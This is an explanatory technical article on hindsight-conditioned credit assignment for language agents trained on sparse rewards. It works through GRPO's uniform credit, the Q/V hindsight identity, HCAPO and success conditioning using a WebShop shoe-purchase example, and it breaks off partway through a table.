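# Hindsight-Conditioned Credit Assignment for Language Agents Trained on Sparse Rewards

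## What goes wrong when an agent is rewarded only at the end of a task?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that came before a high reward. A language agent is a large language model that acts over many steps, for instance by sending commands to a website. Often its only reward is a single score for success or failure at the end, and the training method has to work out how much credit each earlier step deserves. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces this credit assignment problem back to Marvin Minsky in 1961. Hindsight-conditioned credit assignment is a family of solutions that give the model information about how a finished attempt turned out and measure how that information changes the probability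 of each thing the model wrote.

### A failed purchase

A user asks a shopping agent to buy waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in size 9 for under 90 dollars. The agent types a sensible query, opens the right product, selects size 8 and clicks "Buy". The attempt fails because the size is wrong. A negative score for the whole attempt discourages the useful search along with the mistaken selection. *SHARPO* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same example to motivate its method.

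The agent writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model is the policy, π, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token or action in a given context. A turn is one message from the agent together with the website's response, and a trajectory is the complete attempt, from the request to the purchase. The terminal reward is the score at the end, here 0 because the shoes are the wrong size.

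Suppose this agent would succeed in a quarter of its attempts at the same errand. The value V of a state is the expected reward if the agent continues with its current policy, so V is 0.25 at the start. By the time the right product page is open, V has risen to 0.60. On that page the agent selects size 9 five times in eight and then succeeds 90% of the time. It selects size 8 three times in eight and then succeeds 10% of the time, because it occasionally notices the mistake before buying. These success rates are action values, written Q, which give the expected reward after taking a particular action and then following the policy. The advantage of an action is Q minus V, which is +0.30 for size 9 and −0.50 for size 8. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by how often the agent takes each action, so a positive advantage means the action is better than the agent's usual behaviour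 in that state.

### The update

Policy-gradient methods turn advantages into changes to the model's weights:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here θ is the weights of the policy π, J(θ) is the expected reward, and ∇J(θ) is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. E is an average over trajectories that the current policy produces, and the sum runs over the actions aₜ in a trajectory, each taken in a state sₜ. The factor ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction of weight change that makes that action more likely. It is multiplied by the advantage Aₜ, so the update raises the action's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if negative, with a stronger effect when the advantage is larger in magnitude.

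The log-probability of a message is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the sum over messages can also be written as a sum over tokens, each with its own multiplier, called the token credit. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) calls this multiplier the gradient coefficient and uses it to describe several training methods in a common form. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, for example, every token has a coefficient of 1.

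The catch is that nobody knows the true advantages. One remedy is a critic, a separately trained network that predicts V. *DeepSeekMath* avoided this because a critic is typically about as large as the policy itself, and because a reward that arrives only on the last token makes it hard to train one that is accurate at every token. Its replacement was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and compares them with each other. Attempt i, with reward Rᵢ, receives the advantage

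Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token in the attempt receives that same number.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Software that computes the sample standard deviation, dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root, gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things the estimate depends on.

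Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a lone success among eight attempts +2.65, but each success in an evenly split group only +1. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that very easy and very hard tasks can therefore have an outsized effect on training. In their experiments, dropping the division helped on harder tasks and made little difference elsewhere. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that without the division, rare successes on hard questions count for less, though they may be the most instructive.

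### One credit for a whole attempt

The table compares GRPO's credit with the true advantages in the failed purchase. The values are invented for the example, in which this purchase belongs to the group of eight above.

| Action | V before | Q | True advantage | GRPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the sneakers | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 | −0.58 |
| Open the right product | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | −0.58 |
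| Select size 8 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| Buy | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.58 |

In a failed attempt, two good decisions receive the same penalty as the one that caused the failure. Mistakes in successful attempts also get rewarded. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and completes the task. GRPO reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correction.

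Longer tasks make this worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts typical agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A wrong tool call at turn 3 can then lower the credit given to dozens of correct actions after it.

GRPO still trains working agents because errors in credit average out over many attempts. Half of the attempts that begin with the good search succeed. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the search receives credit of +0.75 when the attempt succeeds and −0.25 when it fails. The average is +0.25, which is the search's true advantage. So uniform credit is better described as very noisy than as wrong, at least for the first turn. The noise would average out with enough attempts, but eight is not many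 when each attempt contains thousands of tokens.

The baseline, which the method subtracts from the reward, is also wrong for later turns. The method uses the group mean, which estimates the chance of success at the start of the task (0.25), but on the product page that chance is 0.60. Selecting size 9 therefore earns 0.90 − 0.25 = +0.65 on average, more than twice its true advantage of +0.30, and selecting size 8 earns −0.15 instead of −0.50. An action on that page with an action value of 0.40 would earn +0.15 on average, even though it lowers the chance of success by 0.20. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat this misaligned baseline as one of GRPO's two basic flaws in agent tasks, alongside its inability to estimate Q for individual steps.

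With unlimited data, the misalignment would cancel out. It adds the same 0.35 to the credit of every action on the page, and because the actions' probabilities must sum to one, raising every action's credit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. In practice, perhaps three of the eight attempts reach the page, and all three may select the same size. The extra 0.35 then reinforces that choice whether or not it was a good one.

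### Groups with nothing to compare

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the usual loss and accuracy curves can look stable while this happens. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the gradient is zero in such a group. If training includes a KL penalty, the remaining gradient comes only from that penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model and does not depend on success.

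The frequency of such groups depends on the success rate p and the group size G. All attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, about 10% of groups are uniform at p = 0.25, and 66% are uniform at p = 0.05 or p = 0.95. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a training run in which the share of groups with no gradient peaked at 85%. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and a model's relative performance. However, a weaker model fails whole groups more often in any case, so the correlation does not isolate the harm from the lost gradient.

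*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes the same problem in tool-calling agents, under the name "zero-variance prompts". One common fix, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) attributes to DAPO, is to detect groups with uniform rewards and sample again. For an agent, this requires generating additional complete trajectories. It also discards any useful steps in the failed attempts, since eight failed purchases may well include seven good searches.

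### WebShop and ALFWorld

Much of the research on credit assignment for language agents uses two simulated environments. The sneaker errand belongs to WebShop, an online store that Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built from 1.18 million Amazon products and 12,087 written shopping requests. The agent can search, or click one of the buttons on the current page, and clicking "Buy" ends the attempt. The environment then scores the purchase:

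reward = type match × (matching attributes + matching options + price within limit) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The sneaker request has two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (size) and a price limit, so a product that is wrong only in size scores 0.75 if its product type matches fully. An attempt counts as a success only if it scores 1, although any product that meets the request will do. Papers usually report both the average score and the success rate, and one can rise while the other falls. In *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) added their method to a strong baseline on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the success rate rose from 77.0% to 78.1% while the average score fell from 88.8 to 86.8.

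Choosing the wrong size is also a realistic mistake. In the original experiments by Yao and colleagues, human experts scored 73.9 out of 100 on matching options such as size. An agent trained to imitate human shoppers scored 45.2. Further reinforcement learning lowered that score to 38.9 while raising its scores for attributes, product type and price. The agent's attempts also became about half as long.

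*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of household chores in text. The six types of task are placing an object somewhere, placing it after cleaning it, after heating it or after cooling it, placing two objects, and examining an object under a lamp. The agent issues commands such as going to a cabinet, opening it or taking a mug, and the environment describes the result, or returns "Nothing happens" if the command fails. The agent succeeds by bringing about the state that the goal describes, so if the goal is a hot potato on the countertop, putting a cold one there doesn't count toward the success rate.

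Many later papers copy the training setup of Feng and colleagues, which uses groups of eight attempts and limits each attempt to 50 turns in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. A single ALFWorld attempt can exceed 20,000 tokens. Tan and colleagues, who follow this setup, give a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure in both environments, so a WebShop purchase that scores 0.75 gets the same reward as one that scores 0. They also subtract 0.1 for an invalid command. If the group comparison includes this penalty, it can break a tie among eight failures, but only by how many invalid commands each contains. Evaluations often use 128 tasks, so a single task changes the success rate by 0.8 percentage points.

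Uniform groups are a practical problem in ALFWorld. Shridhar and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning with a reward on completion, using a small model that had to compose commands token by token. The chance of producing a valid ten-token command at random was about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The agent made no meaningful progress, so they switched to imitating a rule-based expert. Modern language models start out more capable. Without training on the tasks, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models that Feng and colleagues used solved 4.1% and 14.8% of them. If every task were equally hard, about 72% and 28% of groups of eight would fail entirely, and the real shares are probably higher because some tasks are harder than others. Uniform groups are also common when the success rate is high. At the 96.3% that Zhang and colleagues report for their 7-billion-parameter agent, roughly three-quarters of groups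 would succeed entirely on the same assumption.

### Scoring text that already exists

Hindsight methods try to extract more information from attempts the agent has already made, and they rely on the fact that a language model can score finished text much faster than it can write new text. The model writes one token at a time because each choice depends on the tokens before it. When scoring, it processes the whole text at once, and a single pass gives a probability for each possible next token at every position. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the agent's actual tokens. The website's responses stay in the context but do not count toward the score, since the agent did not write them. Tan and colleagues found that this kind of scoring took about 8.3% of their total training time.

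The agent's tokens can also be scored again in a different context. For example, the token "8" in the failed purchase might have had a probability of 0.375 when the agent wrote it, but only 0.05 when a transcript of a successful purchase is placed before the text. Its log-probability would then drop from −0.98 to −3.00, a change of −2.01 when calculated from the unrounded values. The model that scores the tokens in their original context is called the student, and the same model with the extra information is called the self-teacher. The self-teacher scores the existing attempt and does not write a better one. When it scores the click on "Buy", size 8 is already in the preceding text, so it scores the click as the next step after that mistake.

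## Why would knowing the outcome reveal which actions mattered?

An action that helps an agent succeed appears more often in its successful attempts than in its attempts overall. Take an agent with a single choice between actions a and b, which it picks with probability 0.5 each. It succeeds 60% of the time after a and 20% of the time after b. The action values Q are therefore 0.6 and 0.2, the value V is 0.4, and the advantages are +0.2 for a and −0.2 for b. In 100 typical attempts the results look like this:

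| Action | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| b | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Of the 40 successes, 30 used a, so learning only that an attempt succeeded raises the probability that the agent chose a from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the probability of b to 0.25. The hindsight ratio is the new probability divided by the old one, which is 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b.

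### The ratio equals Q divided by V

Bayes' rule turns the probability of success after an action into the probability of the action given success:

P(a | s, success) = P(success | s, a) × P(a | s) / P(success | s)

When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the three terms on the right are familiar. P(success | s, a) is Q(s, a), P(a | s) is the policy's own probability π(a | s), and P(success | s) is V(s). Dividing both sides by π(a | s) gives

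P(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = Q(s, a) / V(s)

In the example this is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 for a and 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 for b, as in the table. Since the advantage is Q minus V, it follows that

A(s, a) = V(s) × (hindsight ratio − 1)

The ratio is above 1 when the advantage is positive and below 1 when it is negative. The advantage itself equals the ratio minus 1, multiplied by V. For action a, this is 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.2. Selecting size 9 in the sneaker errand also has a ratio of 1.5 (0.90 / 0.60), but its advantage is +0.30. In a state where success is rare, with V = 0.02, an action with Q = 0.10 has a ratio of 5 and an advantage of only +0.08. Taking logarithms doesn't remove the problem, because the log-ratios of a and b are +0.41 and −0.69 although their advantages are equal and opposite.

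The exact ratio also does not depend on how a particular attempt ended, because it reflects all the attempts the policy might make. A quarter of the successes in the table used b, but b's ratio in those attempts is still 0.5, which counts against it, whereas GRPO would reinforce it. A language model that estimates the ratio after reading one finished attempt is not guaranteed to discount such lucky successes, and Zhang cautions that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from contribution.

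The table shows the effects of actions, and not just an association, as long as s contains everything that influenced the agent's choice apart from chance. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) show in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that an outcome is then equally likely whether the agent happens to take an action in s or someone forces that action. Without this condition, the table could mislead in the same way as medical records in which patients who take a strong drug die more often because doctors give it to the sickest, not because the drug harms them.

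For a language agent, an action can be a whole message or a single token. The identity holds in both cases, and a message's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios.

### Comparing success with failure

The same reasoning applies to failed attempts. The agent fails with probability 1 − Q after taking the action and 1 − V overall, so

P(a | s, failure) = π(a | s) × (1 − Q(s, a)) / (1 − V(s))

For a this is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 1/3, which matches the 20 failures out of 60 in the table. Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, state the success and failure forms together as a lemma. Dividing one by the other cancels the policy's own probability:

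P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure) = [Q / (1 − Q)] / [V / (1 − V)]

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The right-hand side is therefore the odds of success after the action divided by the odds before it, and its logarithm is the change in log-odds. For a, the left side is 0.75 / 0.333 = 2.25. On the right, the odds rise from 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667 to 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, also a factor of 2.25. The log-odds change by +0.81 for a and −0.98 for b.

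The change in log-odds has the same sign as the advantage but a different scale. The success-only ratio can never exceed 1/V, so when an agent succeeds 95% of the time, even a perfect action has a ratio of just 1.05. In the same state, an action with Q = 0.99 would multiply the odds of success by 5.2. When the change in log-odds is small, multiplying it by V(1 − V) approximately recovers the advantage. This gives 0.24 × 0.81 = 0.195 for action a, close to the true 0.2, and −0.235 for action b.

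### The general theory

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) gives a version for rewards of any size, arriving at any step. It identifies four problems with the usual ways of estimating action values. Averaging the rewards that follow an action is noisy, because much of what happens later is unrelated to the action. Many methods reduce the noise by bootstrapping, which means replacing the later rewards with a learned prediction of value, but the prediction is inaccurate when different situations look the same to the agent. Some methods also use time as a stand-in for relevance and give recent actions more credit. Finally, a trajectory normally improves the estimates only for the actions it contains, even if it holds information about the alternatives.

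They proposed learning how probable each action was given what came later, and defined two hindsight distributions. The state-conditional one, hₖ(a | s, y), is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it was in state y exactly k steps later. The return-conditional one, h_z(a | s, z), is the probability that it took a in s, given that its total later reward, or return, was z.

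Theorem 1 uses future states:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E_π[ Σₖ γᵏ × (hₖ(a | s, Sₖ) / π(a | s)) × Rₖ ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and Sₖ and Rₖ are the state and reward k steps later, for k ≥ 1. The discount factor γ shrinks rewards that arrive later. E_π is an average over trajectories that start in s and follow the policy from the first action, which need not be a. Each later reward is multiplied by a ratio, which is the probability that the agent took a in s given the state it later reached, divided by the policy's probability of taking a in s. If a made no difference to reaching that state, the ratio is 1. To turn Q into the advantage, we subtract 1 from every ratio and subtract the policy's average immediate reward from r(s, a). Later rewards whose ratio was 1 then have zero weight.

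In the two-action example, suppose the only reward arrives one step later, in a final state that records just success or failure, and γ is 1. The agent reaches the success state in 40% of attempts, and the ratio for a is 1.5, so Q(a) = 0.4 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.6. The advantage of a is 0.4 × (1.5 − 1) = +0.2. Every successful attempt contributes to this estimate, including those in which the agent chose b.

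Theorem 2 uses the return, and its ratio is the other way up:

V(s) = E_a[ Z × π(a | s) / h_z(a | s, Z) ]

Z is the return, and E_a averages only over trajectories that begin with a. Because Q(s, a) is the average of Z over the same trajectories, subtracting gives the advantage:

A(s, a) = E_a[ (1 − π(a | s) / h_z(a | s, Z)) × Z ]

After a, 60% of attempts have a return of 1, and the ratio is 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3. So V = 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, and the advantage is 0.6 × 1/3 = +0.2, as before. This form updates only the action the agent took, but it needs no separate value function.

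In both formulas, the credit from an attempt is a multiple of its reward, so an attempt that earns 0 contributes nothing. This matters when rewards are sparse, because a batch of eight failed purchases would be as uninformative as it is under GRPO. Scoring failure as −1 and success as 0 leaves the true advantages unchanged and lets failures contribute, but then successes contribute nothing.

Theorem 2 also requires that every return possible from s remain possible after a. Meulemans and colleagues show how easily this requirement fails. If one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives −2, and the policy picks them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, the true advantages are +1 and −2, but the formula gives +1/3 and −4/3. With a 0/1 reward, the problem affects actions that can never succeed, like clicking "Buy" with the wrong size selected. Theorem 2's formula gives that click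 an advantage of zero, but its true advantage is −V. The Q/V identity gives the correct value, because the ratio is 0 and V × (0 − 1) is −V.

### What the early experiments found

Harutyunyan and colleagues estimated a hindsight distribution by training a classifier, alongside the policy, to predict the agent's action from its state at the time and a later state or return. They compared the method with standard policy-gradient training on three small problems, averaging 100 runs on each.

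In Shortcut, the agent moves along a chain of states towards a goal, with a penalty for each step, and can jump straight to the goal from any state. The state-conditional method was quicker to learn to jump. Its advantage was greatest when the agent rarely tried the jump, because an ordinary estimate then has few examples to use, while the hindsight estimate also uses trajectories that took the longer route.

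In the Delayed Effect task, the first choice determines whether the last state brings a reward or a penalty, but the states in between look identical either way. Bootstrapping from those middle states failed, while waiting for the full return worked until the researchers added random rewards along the way. The state-conditional method performed best with this noise. Conditioning on the return was no better than ordinary training, because the return included the noise.

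The last problem, Ambiguous Bandit, has one decision and no delay. Each of two actions usually leads to its own state and occasionally to the other's, and the two states give random rewards from overlapping distributions. Both hindsight methods beat the baseline. When the researchers hid which state the agent had reached, only the return-conditional method still beat the baseline.

These problems were built to expose the four weaknesses, so success on them shows that the method can help but gives little evidence of how often it will. One of the successes does not follow from the theory. In Delayed Effect, a middle state carries no information about the first choice, so an exact hindsight ratio there would be 1 and bootstrapping should still fail. The state-conditional method learned anyway. Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute this to the classifier adapting faster than the policy, which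 happened to push the policy in the right direction. Meulemans and colleagues later found an error in the proof of the theorem that combines the method with bootstrapping, and supplied a corrected version for their own method. Theorem 1 does not depend on the flawed proof.

In *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, Schubert (2022) reran the Shortcut and Delayed Effect tasks with more states and actions and added a simplified game of Pong. The learned hindsight distribution lagged behind the true one, because every change to the policy changes the distribution that the classifier has to learn. With the exact distribution, the same algorithm significantly outperformed the baseline on all the tasks. Extra training data did not necessarily help, and data from a different policy could make the classifier worse. It did help to give the classifier the policy's current probabilities as a starting point,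 an idea from *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Methods that prompt a language model for its own hindsight probabilities avoid this lag, since the same weights can produce both the policy and the hindsight probabilities.

### Unstable ratios

Theorem 2 divides by an estimated probability, so when that probability is small, a small error in the estimate becomes a large error in credit. *Hindsight-DICE* (Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam, 2023) illustrates this with an agent that walks around a grid. A diamond adds 20 points, stepping into fire subtracts 100 and every move subtracts 1, but the agent receives only the total at the end. On one square, moving right leads to a diamond and moving left leads into fire.

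After a return of −100, the ratio π/h on that square was 0.006 for left and 4.019 for right, so the formula gives credits of about −99 and +302. The signs are right, but the credit for moving right is three times the size of the whole return. After a return of 69, the credit for moving right has the wrong sign. The trained agent moved right 84.5% of the time, but the classifier gave that move a probability of only 43.4% given the good result. The ratio is therefore 1.949, and the correct move receives a credit of about −65.

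Velu and colleagues propose training another network to estimate the ratio without dividing one probability by another. The network's target is π/(χh), where χ is the predicted probability of each return from the current state. Multiplying the network's output by χ gives the ratio. By default the result lies between 0 and 1. In tests where all reward arrived at the end, the new method learned faster and scored higher than both standard training and direct division on two grids, a lunar-landing game and two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. On two other robots it did about as well as standard training. Each result averages three runs.

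Keeping the ratio at or below 1 adds stability, but 1 minus the ratio is then never negative, so every action gets credit with the same sign as the return. The sign therefore no longer shows whether an individual action helped or hurt, which is the clearest information the theory provides. On the square next to the fire, the stabilised ratio was 0.139 for both moves after a total of −100, and 0.015 and 0.014 after a total of 69. It differed between good and bad totals but was nearly the same for walking into fire and collecting a diamond. Allowing ratios above 1 made little difference to performance, which also suggests that the gains came largely from something other than reversing the sign for individual actions. Velu and colleagues expect their method to perform poorly when returns are always 0 or 1, because the outcomes vary too little for the classifier to learn from.

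### Too much detail about the future

Conditioning on a future state makes credit estimates noisier when the state reveals too much about which action the agent took. Suppose the final state in the two-action example also records the action. After a success with a, the hindsight probability of a is now 1, and the ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2. After a success with b, both are 0. The average is still correct, since 30% of attempts are successes with a and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. But the variance of the estimate from a single attempt rises from 0.54 to 0.84, and successes with b no longer contribute to the estimate for a.

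Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, a simplified form of the state-conditional method is identical to REINFORCE. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, and it credits each action with all the reward that follows. This is a problem for language agents because the natural choice of state is the transcript so far, which contains every action the agent has taken.

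Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA) conditions on the reward itself or on learned features of whatever produced it. Its estimate is unbiased as long as the information it conditions on captures everything in the situation that affects the reward. For a single decision followed by a single final reward, leaving out irrelevant detail provably never increases the variance, and conditioning on the reward alone provably gives the lowest variance.

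They tested this on a task in which the agent can pick up a key at the start, then collects apples of varying value, and finally needs the key to open a door to a treasure. With 100 steps between the key and the door and exact ratios in every method, COCOA learned to pick up the key almost immediately, matching a method that was given the true action values. Both of the 2019 methods barely improved on REINFORCE. The state included whether the agent was holding the key, so the state-conditional method kept crediting the key for apples. COCOA also did well with learned ratios. But when the treasure was worth the same as one of the apples, the version that conditions on the reward did noticeably worse, because the reward alone no longer distinguished the two. The version with learned features still worked.

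If the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, conditioning on the reward means conditioning on success or failure, as in the Q/V identity. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses richer information about the future. It considers what would have happened if the agent had acted differently and everything else had stayed the same, and it conditions on a summary of the future that carries no information about the action. For a shopping agent, the summary might include that the shoes were out of stock, so the search wouldn't be blamed for the failure.

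### What imitating successes achieves

Developers often fine-tune a language model on its own successful attempts. With enough data, the fine-tuned model chooses each action with its success-conditioned probability, π × Q/V. In the two-action example, the probability of a rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the success rate rises from 0.40 to 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50. A second round with fresh attempts would raise the probability of a to 0.90.

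Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this procedure solves a trust-region problem, meaning that it finds the largest first-order improvement available without moving the policy more than a set distance. The distance is the chi-squared divergence, which for the resulting policy is the average of (hindsight ratio − 1)² over the original policy's actions. A given increase in an action's probability adds more to this divergence if the original policy rarely chose that action. The data determine the distance allowed through what Russo calls action-influence, which is the variance of Q across the agent's actions, divided by V².

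At every state, the relative advantage of the new policy, the chi-squared divergence and the action-influence are equal. In the example, all three are 0.25. The success rate rises by 0.10 from 0.40, so the relative advantage is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. The ratios of 1.5 and 0.5 each differ from 1 by 0.5, so the divergence is 0.5² = 0.25. The action-influence is the variance of Q divided by the square of the original success rate, which is 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25.

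Exact success conditioning therefore cannot lower the chance of success, but it may barely raise it. Russo gives the example of two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If the agent starts by choosing each equally often, one round of conditioning raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain it would get from always taking the better action. Individual decisions in a long task may likewise shift the chance of success only slightly.

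A single small training step that imitates fresh successes points in the same direction as a REINFORCE step and differs only by a factor of one over the success rate. In self-distillation, a student trained to match a self-teacher that gave the exact success-conditioned probabilities would arrive at the policy Russo analyses, so the guarantee would apply. The guarantee does not cover a self-teacher that gets those probabilities wrong.

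The actions that hindsight conditioning favours also depend on how success is defined. If only a perfect WebShop purchase counts, it favours actions that make perfect scores more likely, regardless of their effect on the average. Russo simulates a choice between 99 options whose rewards average 0.5 but are often close to 0 or 1, and one option whose reward is reliably about 0.9. A moderately high threshold for success favours the reliable option and speeds up learning, but if the threshold is too high, the volatile options are favoured because they occasionally score near 1, and the average reward falls.

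### When failures add something

Training on successes alone ignores the 60 failures in the table. Sarangi and Sinha study adding a contrastive term, which pushes the log-probability of successful actions above that of failed ones until the gap reaches a chosen margin. They prove that for a single decision, with a large enough margin and enough weight on imitating successes, the combined method does at least as well as training on successes alone. It does better exactly when the actions that sometimes succeed have different chances of success, as a and b do.

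In one version of the method, the contrastive term measures the gap relative to the original policy. For two actions, this version does worse than success-only training whenever the margin is below the logarithm of the ratio of their Q values, because the contrastive term stops widening the gap before the policy has moved as far as success-only training would move it. For a and b, that threshold is ln(0.6 / 0.2), or about 1.10.

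One experiment tested the methods on a search system that retrieves passages for a query, with another model scoring their relevance. Starting from an early checkpoint with an expected reward of 0.530, success-only training reached 0.647 and the best combination reached 0.684. Direct Preference Optimization, which learns only from contrasts between better and worse answers, lowered the reward to 0.490. Starting from the final checkpoint, the combination reached 0.723 and success-only training reached 0.695, a smaller gap than before.

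The guarantee is hard to carry over to agents. If a whole attempt counts as one action and a checker always gives it the same verdict, every Q is 0 or 1, and Sarangi and Sinha show that training on failures then adds nothing to training on successes. They assume unlimited data, so failures might still help in practice by speeding up learning. If each turn counts as a separate action, the Q values do differ, but the guarantee no longer applies. Sarangi and Sinha construct a task with several decisions in which success-only training does better for every margin and every finite weight, because improving one decision in isolation changes the value of the others.

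## How can a language model score its own actions in hindsight?

Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a separate classifier to estimate hindsight probabilities, which is practical when there are only a few possible actions. A language agent's action is a message, and even a short search query is one of an enormous number of possible strings. A separate hindsight model would have to be another language model, and it would need constant retraining as the policy changes. It takes less compute to put the outcome in the existing model's prompt and have that model rescore the message it already wrote.

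*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) scores actions using hints based on feedback from the environment. The method adds the hints to the prompt, compares each action's log-probability with and without them, and treats the change as evidence of the action's advantage. This assumes that the advantages under some reward function would explain the change, but that function is not guaranteed to be the task's reward function.

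In March 2026, Tan and colleagues published Hindsight Credit Assignment Policy Optimization (HCAPO), which starts from Theorem 1 of the 2019 theory. If the only reward R comes at the end of an attempt with T turns, they take the theorem to suggest this value for the action in turn t:

Qᴴ = ρ × γ^(T−t) × R

Here ρ is the hindsight ratio and γ is the discount factor. The difficulty is estimating ρ.

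### From a score to an update

HCAPO adds the final state of a successful attempt to the prompt and computes a score for each message:

score = exp( (1 / (τ × n)) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens, original context, final state) )

The sum runs over the message's n tokens. Dividing by n keeps messages from scoring lower just for being long. With τ = 1, the score would be the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Tan and colleagues call τ a sharpening temperature, but they set it to 5, which pulls the scores closer together. A geometric mean of 0.30 becomes 0.79, and one of 0.90 becomes 0.98.

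To estimate ρ, HCAPO divides this score by the average score of all turns in the same attempt. It clips the result to between 0.8 and 1.2 and multiplies the clipped value by the discounted return (γ = 0.95), so hindsight can change an action's return by at most a fifth.

An optional smoothing step then averages each turn's weighted return with the next turn's. Tan and colleagues added it because scores in ALFWorld were high for a final action such as cleaning an object, but sometimes low for the walking and opening that had to come first.

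Finally, HCAPO standardises the weighted returns and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage:

A = GRPO advantage + ω × (Qᴴ − mean of Qᴴ) / (standard deviation of Qᴴ)

The GRPO advantage is the trajectory-level part, and the second term is the step-level part, which differs between turns. The main experiments use ω = 1. A "do-no-harm" mask sets negative step-level values to zero in successful attempts.

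With this mask, HCAPO never discourages any action in a successful attempt, because the attempt's GRPO advantage is never negative. If the agent opens the wrong product, goes back and then completes the purchase, HCAPO still reinforces the wrong click, though perhaps less than the correction. Tan and colleagues write that HCAPO penalises redundant actions. As evidence, they report that the share of low-scoring actions fell during training on WebShop, and that attempts shortened to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. But the share of low-scoring actions could also have fallen because scores rise when a policy becomes more certain of everything it does, and attempts could have shortened because the discount alone gives more credit to successes that take fewer turns.

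Subtracting one mean from the returns of many different states also seems to repeat GRPO's misaligned baseline. Tan and colleagues argue that a shared mean works at bottlenecks, which are decisions that can take the agent from a low chance of success to a high one. The mean lies between the two levels, so an action that gets the agent through the bottleneck scores above it and an action that doesn't scores below it. The argument fails elsewhere, because if the mean is 0.5, an action that lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8 still scores above the mean.

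The paper's description of this mean is inconsistent. In the formula, the mean is taken over the group at the same turn number, but in the analysis it is an average over all the states the group visited. If it covers all turns, the discount can easily outweigh hindsight. The clip limits the largest ρ to 1.5 times the smallest, and eight turns of discounting also produce a 1.5-fold difference. In a 50-turn attempt, the first action keeps only 8% of the final reward.

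### The missing denominator

The hindsight ratio divides an action's probability given success by its original probability, but HCAPO never computes the original probability. Tan and colleagues correctly note that averaging an action's hindsight probability over all possible outcomes gives its original probability. They consider that average intractable and replace it with the average hindsight score of the turns in the attempt. But those turns contain different actions in different states, all with the same outcome, so their average score does not estimate the original probability of any one action.

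As a result, an action that was always likely can look important. Suppose that another attempt at the sneaker errand succeeds in four turns, that each action is a single token, and that the self-teacher's probabilities are exactly right. The values in the table are invented but consistent with the earlier example.

| Action | Original probability | Probability given success | Exact ratio | HCAPO's ρ | Weighted return |
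|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the sneakers | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.86 | 7.33 |
| Open the right product | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 8.87 |
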